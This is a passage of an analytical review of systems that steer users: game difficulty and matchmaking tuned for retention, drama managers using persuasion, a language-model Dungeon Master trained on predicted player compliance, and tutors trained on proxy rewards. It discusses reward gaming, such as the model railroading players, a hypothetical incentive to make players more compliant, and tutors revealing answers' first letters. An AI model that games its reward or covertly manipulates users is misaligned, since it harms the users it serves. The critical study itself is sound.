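Even if everyone behaved honestly, the record would be lopsided, because a system collects responses only to what it presents. If a tutor wrongly estimates that a student has mastered fractions, it moves on and may collect no more answers about them. If it wrongly estimates that the student hasn't, it sets more exercises, and the student's correct answers soon raise the estimate. Overestimates are therefore more likely to last.

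A successful system can also make its own user model out of date. In this *personalization paradox*, the system fits its model to a person's behaviour, then changes the surroundings that produced that behaviour. Ontañón and Zhu cite research that found predictive text makes people's writing shorter and more predictable. A system that learned from that writing could predict its users more easily, partly because of its own suggestions.

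In *Personalization Paradox in Behavior Change Apps*, Zhu, Dallal and colleagues (2021) studied the walking app described earlier. They enrolled 53 people and analysed data from the 48 who completed enough of the 21 daily sessions. Each day the app offered users four profiles, invented by the researchers, to compare themselves with. All four had walked less than the user in one set and more in another, while a mixed set had two of each.

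For the first nine days, everyone got random sets. The app then began choosing sets for 23 of the participants, based on how many steps they took and how much their motivation rose after viewing a profile. The other 25 kept getting random sets.

The researchers expected the app's choices to move towards the preferences users had reported in a questionnaire. Instead, the app tended to give people the opposite of what they said they preferred. The questionnaire may have been at fault, since people in the random group also didn't follow their stated preferences when they had a mixed set to choose from.

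Users' choices seemed to become more consistent under personalization, but the app had also narrowed what they could pick. Before personalization began, stable differences between people explained none of the variation in which profiles they picked. Afterwards, these differences explained 36% in the personalized group and 9% in the random group. However, the app offered the personalized group a mixed set of profiles in only 13 of 222 sessions, against 79 of 268 in the random group. Users who were shown only people who walked more could only pick from those people, so their choices would look consistent whatever they preferred.

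There was also no clear evidence that the app worked. The two groups' step counts didn't differ significantly, and their changes in motivation didn't either once the researchers adjusted for gender, race and age. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

Zhu and colleagues suggest making the app offer the mixed set every so often, so that users can contradict its estimate. The drawback is that the mixed set may be worse for the user that day. Offering it shows what users now choose when they have a choice, but not what they preferred before the app changed them.

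### Predictions that alter their own outcomes

When people act on a prediction, they can change whether it comes true. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicted each public middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time and labelled their risk of not doing so as low, moderate or high. It ran from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

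*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) checked a system's predictions of whether about 215,000 students would graduate on time. Almost 97% of students labeled low-risk did, compared with fewer than 70% of those labeled high-risk. The system ranked students fairly well but consistently underestimated their chances, especially those of White students. Among students who actually had an 80% chance of graduating, White students scored around 0.35 and non-White students around 0.6. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would therefore have put White students ahead of non-White students at equal risk.

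The purpose, however, was to help students rather than to predict well. Perdomo and colleagues argue that a high-risk label should be a "self-negating prophecy", because it should bring the student help. If the help worked perfectly, students labelled high-risk would graduate as often as anyone else, and the label would look wrong.

To find out whether the label helped, the researchers compared students just below the system's cutoff, who received the high-risk label, with students just above it, who received a moderate-risk label. The two groups were otherwise nearly alike. The high-risk label appeared to raise the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12, so the true effect could be zero.

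It is hard to say why the effect wasn't clearer. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and kept no systematic record of what they did. Some schools may have done nothing. The label itself might also have done harm. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Black students from Wisconsin say that the words "high risk" discourage students who are already struggling. That would make the prediction more likely to come true, though we can't tell from their account how often this happened.

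A prediction can also affect the data used to train the next model. The state retrained its models every year on earlier students, and three of the five cohorts used to train the eighth-grade model for 2020–21 had already received scores. If a warning had led a school to help a student who then graduated, the new model would have learned that similar students were fairly likely to graduate, and it might have failed to flag the next one. Game companies that predict churn (a player's stopping for a set period) and then try to prevent it face the same problem, unless they leave alone some of the players they expect to lose, as a comparison group.

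## Difficulty adjustment and matchmaking in games

Game companies can steer players by changing how hard a game is or whom they play against. Some use rules that designers wrote, while others optimize for how long people keep playing.

### The AI Director's fixed rules

Valve based the AI Director's cycle of build-up, peak and rest on Counter-Strike, an earlier team shooter. Booth explains that constant combat is tiring and long quiet spells are boring, but that Counter-Strike's unpredictable swings between the two kept people playing the same few maps for years.

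The Director uses the highest of the four players' stress estimates, so one player in serious trouble gives the whole team a rest. During a rest it creates no new special zombies and sends no mobs, which otherwise arrive at random intervals of 90 to 180 seconds. Bosses still appear, because leaving them out would affect the pacing too much.

The Director steers players because it is designed to change how stressed they feel, but its fixed rules don't depend on who keeps playing.

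Thue and Bulitko, computer scientists at the University of Alberta, describe the Director as a manager that changes how the game world responds to a player's actions. Their framework also covers PaSSAGE, which adapts a story to its player. In the general version, the manager learns a model of each player and adjusts the game to provide more of what that player finds rewarding. The systems below instead try to increase how much people play, which may differ from what they find rewarding.

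### Difficulty as an optimization problem

*Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes a system at the publisher Electronic Arts that sets difficulty to maximize the number of rounds a person plays. Earlier methods made a game easier when a player seemed frustrated, but had no principled way to decide how much easier.

The system represents a player's progress as a graph. Each state is a level and an attempt, such as the third try at level 40. From there the player can win and move to the next level, lose and try again, or churn, which here means not playing for seven days. Past players' records supply the churn rates, and the system controls only the chance of winning. The expected number of rounds from any state is:

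R = 1 + w × (1 − a) × N + (1 − w) × (1 − b) × T

Here w is the chance of winning, a and b are the chances of churning after a win and after a loss, N is the expected number of rounds from the next level onwards, and T is the expected number from another try at this level. The system starts at the end of the game and works backwards, choosing the best w for each state. It optimizes over the whole game and does not discount later rounds.

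Suppose N is 20, T is 21 and 2% of players quit after a win. If 10% quit after a loss, the winning branch gives 0.98 × 20 = 19.6 rounds and the losing branch gives 0.9 × 21 = 18.9, so the system should make the level easy. If only 2% quit after a loss, the losing branch gives 20.6 rounds and the level should be hard. Because R changes linearly with w, the best choice is always the easiest or hardest level the designers allow. The system therefore helps players when they are likely to quit and may give them harder levels when they are patient.

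This target causes a problem at the last level. Finishing the game leads to no further rounds, so the formula always favours making the last level as hard as possible. Xue and colleagues chose to count rounds partly to stop the system from rushing people to the end, and the target does prevent that.

Xue and colleagues tested the system in a mobile puzzle game with more than 200 levels, in which players line up three matching items. Each round starts from one of 100 arrangements of the board. On one level, players won 75% of rounds on the easiest board and 15% on the hardest, so the system could change the difficulty by choosing the board. The researchers wanted the adjustment to be invisible because, they argue, winning would feel like less of an accomplishment if players noticed that a level's goal had become easier.

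The control group got random boards. The share of players who got chosen boards rose from 10% to 40% and then 70% over about six months. Depending on the phase and the type of phone, the chosen boards increased rounds played by 4.4% to 7.9% and playing time by 4.4% to 9.0%. Revenue didn't change significantly, perhaps because the players the system kept were unlikely to spend money.

This was a working feedback loop, and Xue and colleagues report using the technique in several EA games. The system's user model was crude, consisting only of the level and the number of attempts. EA kept updating the churn rates and board difficulties from new play, including play the system had already influenced.

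We can't tell from the results whether people enjoyed the game more. Someone who has failed a level 20 times would probably welcome an easier board. But harder boards could also lead to extra rounds, because patient players would take longer to finish a level. The paper reports totals for each group, which combine the two effects.

### Choosing opponents to keep people playing

Most online games match people of similar skill, using ratings like those described earlier. *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017) instead proposes matching people so that as few as possible stop playing. The team worked at EA and included some of the researchers who worked on the difficulty system.

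The method first uses skill ratings to predict the result of each possible match. It then predicts each player's chance of churning after each result, given their recent record. Finally, it chooses the set of pairings with the lowest total churn risk.

Chen and colleagues give average seven-day churn rates from a popular EA game:

| Previous two results | Churn after a win | Churn after a loss |
|---|---|---|
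| Two losses | about 2.65% | 5.1% |
| Two wins | 3.7% | 4.9% |

Suppose a player who has lost two games in a row meets one who has won two in a row. Ignoring draws, if the player on the losing streak wins, the two players' churn rates add up to 2.65% + 4.9% = 7.55%. If the player on the winning streak wins, they add up to 5.1% + 3.7% = 8.8%. The system therefore loses fewer players on average when the player on the winning streak loses.

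A matchmaking system can't decide who wins, but it can change the odds by choosing opponents. In a hypothetical group of four, two strong players have each lost twice, two weak players have each won twice, and strong players beat weak ones 80% of the time. Matching by skill gives everyone an even chance, and the four churn rates add up to 16.35%. Matching each strong player with a weak one gives both weak players an 80% chance of losing but reduces the total to 15.6%, so a system that minimizes churn would choose those matches.

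If the weak players had been the ones losing, they would not get the same help. Matching them with strong players on winning streaks would raise the total to 17.1%, so the system would match by skill. The weak players would get an even match rather than an easy one, because nobody in the pool is weaker.

The gain depends on the same result affecting some players more than others. About 20% of matches in this game were draws, however unequal the players were, so if each result had the same effect on every player, every set of pairings would produce the same total.

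The churn rates also don't prove that losing makes people quit. Someone might lose three times because they are tired, then stop for the same reason. In that case, an easy opponent would help less than the table suggests.

Chen and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, which they set up with data from 36.9 million real matches. They counted players as churned after eight hours without a match, so many of these players may only have stopped for the night. In pools of 200 to 500 players, the method kept 0.3% to 1.1% more players per round than skill matching did, but in pools of 100, skill matching kept slightly more.

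### Losing streaks, bots and pay-to-win

The 2017 method considers only the next match. *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games* (Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei, Management Science, 2026) also considers the matches after that, which matters because current pairings determine which players will later be close to quitting.

In a simple model of matchmaking, strong players always beat weak ones, and anyone who loses twice in a row quits. Consider two strong players who have just lost and two weak players who have just won. If players are matched by skill, the strong players meet and one of them loses again and quits, leaving three players. If each strong player meets a weak one instead, all four stay, but both weak players are one loss from quitting.

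The best policy in the model uses as many of these mismatches as it can. When there are too many weak players, it sometimes also matches strong players with weak ones who are about to quit, as Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei explained in a 2022 summary. Those weak players lose and leave, but the total can still rise because the strong players who stay can be given more easy wins later.

The model also covers bots and *pay-to-win*, in which players can buy an advantage. A bot can lose without quitting, and better matchmaking reduces the number of bots a game needs. Pay-to-win makes some weak players stronger, which changes the mix of skill levels. This can increase engagement when most players are weak, and in some cases even weak players who don't pay are better off.

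For a more realistic case, the researchers used 5.4 million matches on Lichess, an online chess site, to estimate how likely players were to quit after different runs of results. They then modelled the effects of different matchmaking policies, without running a live trial. The best policy would have increased engagement by 4% to 6% compared with skill matching, or reduced the percentage of bots by 3%.

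INFORMS's press release, *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing, Study Finds* (2026), makes the result sound more established than it is. It also mentions gains of up to 50%, but only under certain theoretical conditions.

The calculation holds under several assumptions. In an online appendix, Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei vary the mix of skill levels and how many past matches affect a player's decision to quit. The gain over skill matching stays between about 3% and 7%. Random matching does worse than skill matching in every case, by 1.5% to 8%.

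In the appendix, Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei also prove that the total benefit is finite. This corrects the 2017 paper, which suggested that an average gain of 0.7% per round would compound to 15% over 20 rounds and keep growing.

A bigger uncertainty is how players would respond if they worked out how they were being matched. In the model, players react only to wins and losses. A chess player who realized that two wins usually bring a much stronger opponent might find winning less satisfying, or lose on purpose.

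### What companies have tested on real players

Live evidence for this kind of matchmaking comes from a different company, the Chinese games company NetEase. *EnMatch* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a NetEase system that forms teams to maximize the predicted chance that each player will play again within 30 minutes. The system learns how to form teams by reinforcement learning, and can refuse to put together players whose skill levels are too far apart.

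NetEase compared this matchmaking system with others for two weeks in two games. In an online basketball game, people played about 13% more matches with it than with two systems designed for fairness. In a role-playing game with teams of 15, they played about 16% more. Three other methods that NetEase had adjusted for engagement also beat the fairness-based ones. Part of the increase could be misleading if lopsided matches end sooner, since people would have time for more matches.

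Other developers still optimize for close matches. *CHAMP* (2026) reports a test of more than 30 days with tens of millions of players in a popular online battle game. The researchers judged the system by how often one team took a commanding early lead in gold or kills, and the system made these one-sided matches less common.

In the best-known live test, Activision loosened skill matching in early 2024 for half of the North American players of Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III. After a month, it divided these players into ten groups by skill and compared each group with similar players under the usual system. In nine groups, fewer players returned within 14 days. Only the most skilled tenth returned more often.

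Matches also became more lopsided for everyone. Players in eight of the ten groups became more likely to quit during a match, while the top tenth became less likely to. The weakest 20 to 30% of players got fewer kills per minute.

Some press accounts misread these results. TweakTown's *Activision ran a secret experiment with 50% of Call of Duty's players* said that, outside the top tenth, the rate of return was down "by a staggering 90%". GamesIndustry.biz's *Over 90% of Call of Duty players play less without skills-based matchmaking* said that the quit rate "rose by 80%", when in fact it rose for 80% of players. Activision acknowledges that the drop in returning players may look small, but argues that it would compound. If the weakest players leave, the next weakest start losing more and leave too, until only experts are left. This is a prediction, because the test lasted only a month.

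Activision also tried matching players more tightly by skill. This time the quit rate fell for 90% of players, but the most skilled had a worse experience, and the company decided against it. In another test, it kept tight matching only for the weakest quarter of players, and player numbers still fell within two weeks.

Activision found that fairer matches kept more people playing. This doesn't contradict the case for mismatches, because Activision compared skill matching with a looser form of skill matching, not with a system that chose mismatches to suit each player's record. In the Lichess model, skill matching kept more people playing than random matching did, and carefully chosen mismatches kept more still, which is consistent with both findings.

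### Whether people who keep playing are enjoying themselves

Activision defends its use of retention by arguing that retention goes along with enjoyment. In its surveys, players reported less fun when more matches were lopsided and when more people quit. The link is plausible because people play games in their free time and can stop whenever they like, so a shooter that nobody enjoyed would struggle to bring them back two weeks later.

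However, the correlation between retention and fun may not hold when a system optimizes for retention. Activision observed it in matches that no one had arranged to maximize retention. A system that searches for whatever keeps people playing will also find cases where they keep playing without having fun, such as a level that a patient player finds tedious but wants to finish. Xue and colleagues could have checked for this by surveying both groups. They could also have given everyone random boards at the end. If the players who were used to getting chosen boards had then quit faster than the control group, that would have suggested the system had made them dependent on its help.

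Some players may be worse off even if average enjoyment rises. In the four-player example, the strong players get an easier match, but the weak ones get a harder one. *Match experiences affect interest* analysed about six million matches in a mobile board game and found that weaker opponents reduced churn more than evenly matched ones. But whenever a player gets a weaker opponent, that opponent faces a stronger one, and the study found that much stronger opponents increased churn. I would worry less about the fairness of a difficulty system, because it can make a puzzle easier for one person without making it harder for another.

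Concealment makes it harder for players to object. Video Games Chronicle's *Removing skill-based matchmaking leads to a drop in players, Activision study suggests* (2024) notes that Activision ran its experiment without informing players. Companies have reasons for secrecy, since people who know they are in a test may behave differently, and players who know the exact rules can exploit them. A company can still say in general terms what its matchmaking is for.

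Activision has been inconsistent in how openly it explains its matchmaking. It clearly advertised "open" playlists in Black Ops 7, where matchmaking gives less weight to skill. In July 2026 the company added another matchmaking system to that game, inspired by older Call of Duty games. Mahmoud's *Call of Duty offers 'clarity' on new matchmaking system* reports that many players were confused and that Activision responded with a short explanation instead of full details. GamesRadar+'s *Activision admits Call of Duty matchmaking used to be better* reports that the company also promised open playlists for the test version of Modern Warfare 4.

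When that game came out in October, players had to work out which playlists used open matchmaking. Highton (2026) acknowledges in *Does Modern Warfare 4 Have SBMM or Open Matchmaking?* having first reported that there were none. Players later noticed that some playlists kept the same people together after a match and had a much wider range of skill.

Spending would be a more worrying target than retention. Chen and colleagues say that their 2017 method could maximize spending instead, but they didn't test this. People who stop enjoying a game tend to leave, which somewhat limits how badly a system trained for retention can treat them. The limit is weaker when the target is spending, because a frustrating loss could prompt a purchase. In a pay-to-win game, a matchmaker rewarded for sales might learn to put players against opponents who had bought better weapons when those players were most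 likely to buy one themselves.

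## Game masters that steer a story

Difficulty systems and matchmakers change how hard a game is. A game master can also change the plot and use characters' dialogue to influence players' decisions.

### The drama manager's problem

In an interactive story, players want to act freely while the author wants certain events to happen. A game based on Little Red Riding Hood, for example, might need the wolf to eat Granny and a hunter to rescue her. If the player, as Red, kills the wolf on the path, neither event can happen. Writing a storyline for every choice soon becomes impractical, since ten two-way choices in a row would lead to 1,024 endings. Riedl, Thue and Bulitko point out in *Game AI as Storytelling* that the amount of material at least doubles at every branching point, though each player sees only one branch.

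A *drama manager* is software that handles this conflict during play. Riedl and colleagues describe one that plans a chain of events, each with conditions that earlier events must bring about. For example, the wolf can eat Granny only if it is alive and has heard about her. When a player breaks one of these conditions, the manager searches for another way to reach the author's goals, perhaps by bringing in a second wolf.

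Drama managers can cause an event, prevent it or hint at it. *Learning to Influence Emotional Responses for Interactive Storytelling* (Roberts, Narayanan and Isbell, 2009) discusses a criticism that one well-known design relied too much on causing events and so left players with fewer real choices. Hints leave players more choice, but an author can't be sure players will follow them.

Riedl and colleagues want the manager to produce a structured story without reducing the player's "perceived agency", the feeling of being able to affect what happens. A manager could meet that standard by giving players choices that affect the story or by hiding the fact that their choices have no effect.

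### Choosing events to suit the player

PaSSAGE, which Thue presents in *Player-informed Interactive Storytelling* (2007), picks story events to match each player's preferences. Its user model consists of five numbers, one for each style of play: Fighter, Method Actor, Storyteller, Tactician and Power Gamer (who likes collecting riches and special items). Each number starts at 1, and the player's actions raise or lower it, typically by 40 or 100. For example, attacking a stranger raises the Fighter number, and refusing a reward lowers the Power Gamer number.

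Story authors rate each course of action by how much each type of player should enjoy it. PaSSAGE multiplies each rating by the player's number for that type, treating negative numbers as 0, and adds up the results. For example, a player might have 41 for Fighter, 241 for Tactician, 1 for Storyteller, 1 for Power Gamer and 0 for Method Actor. An option rated 2 for Fighter, 1 for Tactician, 1 for Storyteller and 2 for Power Gamer scores 82 + 241 + 1 + 2 = 326. An option rated 2 for Storyteller and 4 for Power Gamer scores only 6, so PaSSAGE chooses the first.

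PaSSAGE then uses hints to steer the player towards that option. In Thue's test game, a troll guards a bridge, and the player can either fight it or look for a rare mushroom. If PaSSAGE has chosen the fight, the troll taunts the player instead of answering neutrally, and the game reorders the player's possible replies to encourage an aggressive one. The mushroom hunt remains available. The hints may also distort the user model. PaSSAGE treats actions as evidence of preferences, so it can overestimate how much a player likes fighting if they fought only because the troll taunted them.

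Thue analysed data from 101 people, mostly psychology students. About half played a story that PaSSAGE adapted, and the others played one of two fixed stories. None of the players knew that some of the stories adapted. They then rated their story from 1 to 5 on several scales.

The overall results were inconclusive. Thue reports 73% confidence that the adaptive stories scored higher on fun, 74% on influence over the story and 37% on wanting to play again. Researchers usually look for at least 95%, and 50% would mean that the averages were equal.

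Some groups seemed to benefit more. Among 57 inexperienced players who found the game easy to follow, the average rating for fun was 3.37 with PaSSAGE and 3.03 without, a difference with 91% confidence. But Thue compared 18 overlapping groups. If PaSSAGE had no effect and the groups had been independent, at least one would have had about an 82% chance of reaching 91% confidence. The overlap makes the true chance lower, but the result is still weak evidence.

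Among the first 86 players, women with gaming experience who thought the game was easy to follow seemed to find PaSSAGE's stories more engaging, with 93% confidence. To check this result, Thue recruited 15 more women who played games, and the confidence fell to 72%.

Later work was more encouraging. Riedl and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment in which players reported more fun when a game adapted to a model of them. Thue (2015) proposed a way to separate the effect of fitting a story to a particular player from the effect of adapting it at all. The distinction matters because players might enjoy a story that responds to them even if the software has misjudged their tastes.

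PaSSAGE updates its estimate of the player, but it uses marks and a selection rule that were fixed in advance. It can misjudge people, but it has no way to learn that changing them would bring a higher score.

### Sales techniques as story tools

PaSSAGE tries to give players what they already like, whereas *computational influence* tries to get players to want what the author wants. Its developers, Roberts and Isbell, worked at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Roberts (2008), in *Computational Influence for Training and Entertainment*, describes players' free exploration as a potential threat to the narrative. The 2009 paper proposes reducing that threat with six principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini:

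- *reciprocation*: people feel obliged to return favours
- *consistency*: they want to act in line with what they have already said or done
- *social proof*: they look to people like themselves to decide what to do
- *liking*: they are more willing to do things for people they like
- *authority*: they tend to obey authority
- *scarcity*: they want something more if it will soon be unavailable

If the author wants the player to visit a castle, for example, a character could give the player a free sword and then ask for help at the castle. Another character could mention that the castle gates close for the winter tomorrow. The author would specify only the goal, and the software would work out how to apply the principles. Roberts and colleagues write that a drama manager could bring players' goals into line with the author's "without them realizing it is doing so".

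The prototype in the 2009 paper was much less automatic. The researchers wrote the text and questions in advance and added videos from YouTube, and players' answers to multiple-choice questions moved the story along. The experiments were still being planned. *Using Influence and Persuasion to Shape Player Experiences*, by Roberts, Furst and colleagues, reports a pilot study indicating that social influence can guide players' decisions in an online choose-your-own-adventure story. That supports the basic idea, but it is harder to get software to write good persuasion itself and to show that players enjoy the story more as a result.

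Roberts and colleagues argue that the method strictly preserves players' freedom, because it only makes them more likely to comply and they can always refuse. This is true of each player, but the author can still largely decide where players go as a group. For example, half of them might visit the castle without being given the sword, and 90% after receiving it.

### A Dungeon Master trained on predicted compliance

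In the tabletop game Dungeons & Dragons, the game master is called the Dungeon Master. In *I Cast Detect Thoughts*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to do one part of the job, getting a player to take a particular action.

They built about 47,000 dialogues from a forum where people play by taking turns to post. Players there often announce an *ability check*, a die roll that decides whether they succeed at something such as noticing a danger or persuading a guard. The researchers used 23 types of check, which gave them a simple record of what each player tried to do. Training then had four steps:

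1. **State an intent.** The Dungeon Master starts with a goal in plain language, such as getting the players to discover goblins by the road. The researchers had GPT-3 infer intents from the transcripts, including what the player did next. Since a Dungeon Master can't see the next turn during play, they also trained a model to propose intents from the story so far. Human judges found 85% of the inferred intents and 75% of the proposed ones reasonable.
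2. **Write guidance.** The model writes something for the player to read, such as "You notice some movements in the bushes."
3. **Predict the player's action.** A separate player model predicts which check the player will make, in this case probably perception. It matched the real player's choice about 71% of the time. People who attempted the same task managed only about 76%.
4. **Give a reward.** Another model converts the intent into a type of check. The reward is 1 if this matches the predicted check and 0 if it doesn't.

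The best version produced almost three times as many good replies as a model trained only to imitate human Dungeon Masters. A good reply had to sound natural, fit the story and guide the player to the intended action. The starting point was low, since crowdworkers judged that only 17% of the imitating model's replies would lead to the right action. The replies also became less fluent, possibly because the researchers used a smaller model for this stage of training.

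The reward measures whether a player model predicts that the player will comply. It doesn't measure enjoyment, and no one in the study played a game with the trained Dungeon Master. Crowdworkers read its replies and wrote down which check they thought the player would make. Real players might comply less often than the player model predicts, because training favours any wording that leads the player model to predict compliance, even when the prediction is wrong.

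Another way to earn the reward is to tell the player what to do. In one of the paper's examples, a druid called Kif is looking for shelter in a lifeless town. The human Dungeon Master replied that some of the houses seemed unoccupied and that there might be a tavern. The trained model's intent was to hint that Kif should use his powers to sense people or animals inside the houses. Its reply repeated most of that intent almost word for word, which left Kif little to work out. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't distinguish such heavy-handed direction, which players call "railroading", from subtle hints.

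The player model didn't change while the Dungeon Master trained against it, so this system couldn't learn to make players more compliant. Retraining on live players could create that incentive. Suppose independent players follow 60% of hints and compliant ones follow 95%. The Dungeon Master would then earn more reward from compliant players, and with a long enough horizon it could gain by letting players' own ideas fail until they stopped trying them.

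### Rewriting the game master's prompts

A game master can be trained on players' own judgements instead of predicted compliance. *Towards Self-Evolving Narrative Systems* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such game master, tested on a text version of a prison escape from the role-playing game Divinity: Original Sin 2.

The author sets out nine scenes, including the key decisions and how each scene ends. A language model fills these in with story steps before play begins. When a player types something, the system scores its similarity to each prepared step from −1 to 1.

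| Highest similarity | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0.70 or more | Moves to the best-matching prepared step |
| From 0.40 up to 0.70 | Writes a new step |
| Below 0.40 | Lets the player keep exploring the current scene |

Even the last option can include some steering. When a player stopped to look at a puddle during a tense escape, the system described the blood and sewage in it, then added "Eyes up" and "We move."

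The researchers chose the thresholds from pilot observations, and acknowledge that the similarity score can't reliably tell a refusal from a postponement.

After playing, people rate the story's coherence, the characters' consistency and their own influence over events from 1 to 5, and add comments. A second language model analyses this feedback and records of play, then edits the first model's prompts. In the opening scene, a character called Fane offers to help the player escape, but the original prompt ended the scene only if the player used phrases such as "I accept your terms". Players needed an average of 3.2 attempts. The edited prompt accepted any clear agreement, including "I'm in". Designers can read and reverse an edit like this, which is much harder with a change to a model's weights.

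Ten experienced role-players and two professional game designers tested the system. In the first comparison, the structured story scored 0.5 higher for both coherence and character consistency than one that a language model generated scene by scene, but 0.2 lower for players' influence. In the second comparison, which tested the prompt edits, coherence rose from 3.9 to 4.2 and consistency from 4.3 to 4.6. Influence rose from 3.3 to 3.5, but that increase was not significant at the 5% level.

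The players' comments are harder to interpret. In the second comparison, eight of the twelve players complained that their choices made no difference in the unedited system, and two complained about this in the edited one. But only four of the same twelve had made that complaint about the same unedited system in the first comparison. Three players complained in the first comparison that the unedited system's scenes wouldn't end, and seven did in the second, compared with three for the edited system. Either the counts are unreliable or the players judged the unedited system more harshly when they compared it with a better one.

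If players' standards can shift that much within a few hours of play, longer use could cause bigger problems. Ratings depend partly on what players have come to expect. Someone who rates a story 2 for influence today might rate it 4 after months of games in which choices rarely mattered. The higher score would look like evidence that the second model's edits had worked, and the ratings would not include players who had quit.

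Developers could check for this by asking new players to compare early and recent versions, and regular players to try an early one again. They could also count how often different choices led to different events, which would show whether players had gained real influence or only felt that they had.

The choice of feedback matters too. A company could run a similar loop on a commercial game such as AI Dungeon, which generates its stories with a language model. Its records might include session lengths and purchases as well as ratings. If the company told the second model to increase time played, the model might learn to end every scene on a cliffhanger.

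### Consent to hidden guidance

People who play Dungeons & Dragons know that someone will be guiding them, but they usually don't want to know exactly how, because that would spoil the surprise. In a computer game, they may not realise that anything is guiding them. Roberts (2010), in *Computational techniques for reasoning about and shaping player experiences in interactive narratives*, calls players "often unknowing" participants in creating the experience. Thue told his participants about the adaptive stories only after they had finished, to avoid biasing their ratings. Players of a commercial game get an explanation only if the company chooses to give one.

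Players who agree to an adaptive story can reasonably be taken to accept guidance within it, even if the game hides the details. If they know that the plot responds to them, they have little reason to object when a troll taunts them into a fight. It is much less clear that they have agreed to guidance about their time or money. Scarcity can make a player hurry to a castle before its gates close, but it can also make them spend real money on a sword before an offer ends. Likewise, a character the player has grown fond of can ask for help with a quest, or ask the player to stay for another hour.

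## Tutors that choose what a student does next

Tutors steer people through lessons instead of stories. Developers can train them on different rewards, such as a correct second attempt at a question or the score on a final test, and see what each reward leads a tutor to teach.

Researchers have worked on tutors that choose what a student does next for more than 60 years. Richard Smallwood's 1962 dissertation described a teaching machine that used students' responses to decide what to present, and it seems to have been the first to try this on real students. Modern tutors mostly make small choices, such as which hint to give, whether to show a solved problem or set an unsolved one, and when a student has practised enough.

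### Choosing a hint

CK-12, a US non-profit, runs free online science courses. When a student gets a practice question wrong, the software shows one piece of help and asks them to try again. The help might be a hint, a paragraph from the lesson, definitions of key words or the first letter of the answer. For *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025) had the software pick help at random for several months, then used the records to estimate the effects of about 43,000 pieces of help.

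The system is a *multi-armed bandit*, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. For each question, it estimates the average reward that follows each piece of help and picks the one with the highest estimate. It doesn't plan ahead, and it gives every student the same help on the same question.

The best help depends on the reward. These are the results for one biology question about proteins in cell membranes:

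| Help shown | Correct on second attempt | Ability estimate for the session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | −0.167 |
| Paragraph from the lesson | 77.4% | 0.088 |
| Hint that "mono-" means single | 69.3% | 0.195 |

The ability estimate reflects students' first attempts at all the questions in the session. A tutor rewarded for correct second attempts would show the paragraph, while one rewarded for ability would give the hint. The hint may do better over the session because knowing a prefix can help with other questions too. But each ability estimate has a margin of error of about 0.12, so the hint's lead could be chance.

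The trade-off is clearer across the 178 biology questions where the choice of help had a detectable effect on ability. Schmucker and colleagues estimate that with a policy trained on second attempts, students would get 67.2% of those attempts right and have an average ability of 0.250. With a policy trained on ability, they would get 60.6% right, but their average ability would rise to 0.332. The researchers settled on a reward that weights second attempts at 0.4 and ability at 0.6. With that reward, students would get 63.7% of second attempts right and average ability would stay at 0.332.

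Those 178 questions were only 13% of the biology questions in the study. A single hint is one of many things that affect a whole session, so its effect is hard to detect. Across the six courses, the choice of help had a detectable effect on second attempts for about 70% of questions, but on ability for only 11%. When the data can't show that the combined reward would lead to a better choice, the system trains on second attempts instead.

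This is a sensible way to deal with noise, but it means the short-term proxy determines many of the choices. For questions that ask students to type an answer, the final policy revealed the first letter about a third of the time, which helps students on their second attempt whether or not it teaches them any biology.

In a live test covering 166,000 practice sessions, students did significantly better with the trained policy than with randomly chosen help. Schmucker and colleagues also studied tailoring help to each student, using data such as ability estimates and response times. For some questions the best help varied between students, but the differences were often too small for tailoring to beat giving every student the same well-chosen hint. For this kind of decision, a tutor may gain little from a detailed user model.

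### Worked examples, problems and skipped practice

Two projects at North Carolina State University used rewards based on test scores. In the first, Jung, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, in *More, May not the Better*, trained a policy to decide whether a student should solve the next problem or study a worked example. The reward was *normalized learning gain*, the improvement in a student's score divided by the largest improvement possible:

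(score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A student who goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has a gain of 0.5, while one who drops from 0.95 to 0.85 has a gain of −2. A small drop by a strong student can therefore outweigh several weaker students' progress, so training on this reward favors tutors that are careful with their best students.

Jung and colleagues trained the policy on records from 635 earlier students of a probability tutor. They gave the tutor to 79 computer science students as homework. It followed the trained policy for 24 of them and rules written by an experienced teacher for the other 55. The trained-policy group scored lower before using the tutor (0.74 against 0.80) but higher afterwards (0.77 against 0.73), a significant difference once the researchers adjusted for the earlier scores. Both groups solved about 45% of the problems themselves, so the benefit probably came from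 when the tutor showed examples rather than how many it showed.

The second experiment was less successful. The researchers trained one policy on data from both the probability tutor and a logic tutor, then tried it on 66 students learning logic. Estimates from past data had ranked the policy above four alternatives, but in the trial its students scored 0.61, which was not significantly different from the 0.66 scored by students under the expert's rules.

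The other project tried to save students time. Alam, Mostafavi and colleagues, in *How Much Training is Needed?*, trained a policy to decide when a student could skip a practice problem in the logic tutor. The reward was:

final test score × (1 − time spent on the problem)

A skipped problem counts as taking no time. Suppose a student would score 0.7 on the test, and the next problem would take 0.5 on the time scale. Assigning the problem earns the tutor a reward of 0.35, while skipping it earns 0.7. Skipping would still earn more even if it lowered the student's score to 0.4. This gives the tutor a strong incentive to skip problems, but a separate rule required students to solve at least one at each level.

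Among the 212 students who finished, those with the trained policy spent an average of 38.5 minutes on practice, compared with 60.0 minutes for those who solved every problem. The two groups' test scores were almost identical, at 0.686 and 0.685. A tutor rewarded for session length would have earned more reward by having students solve every problem.

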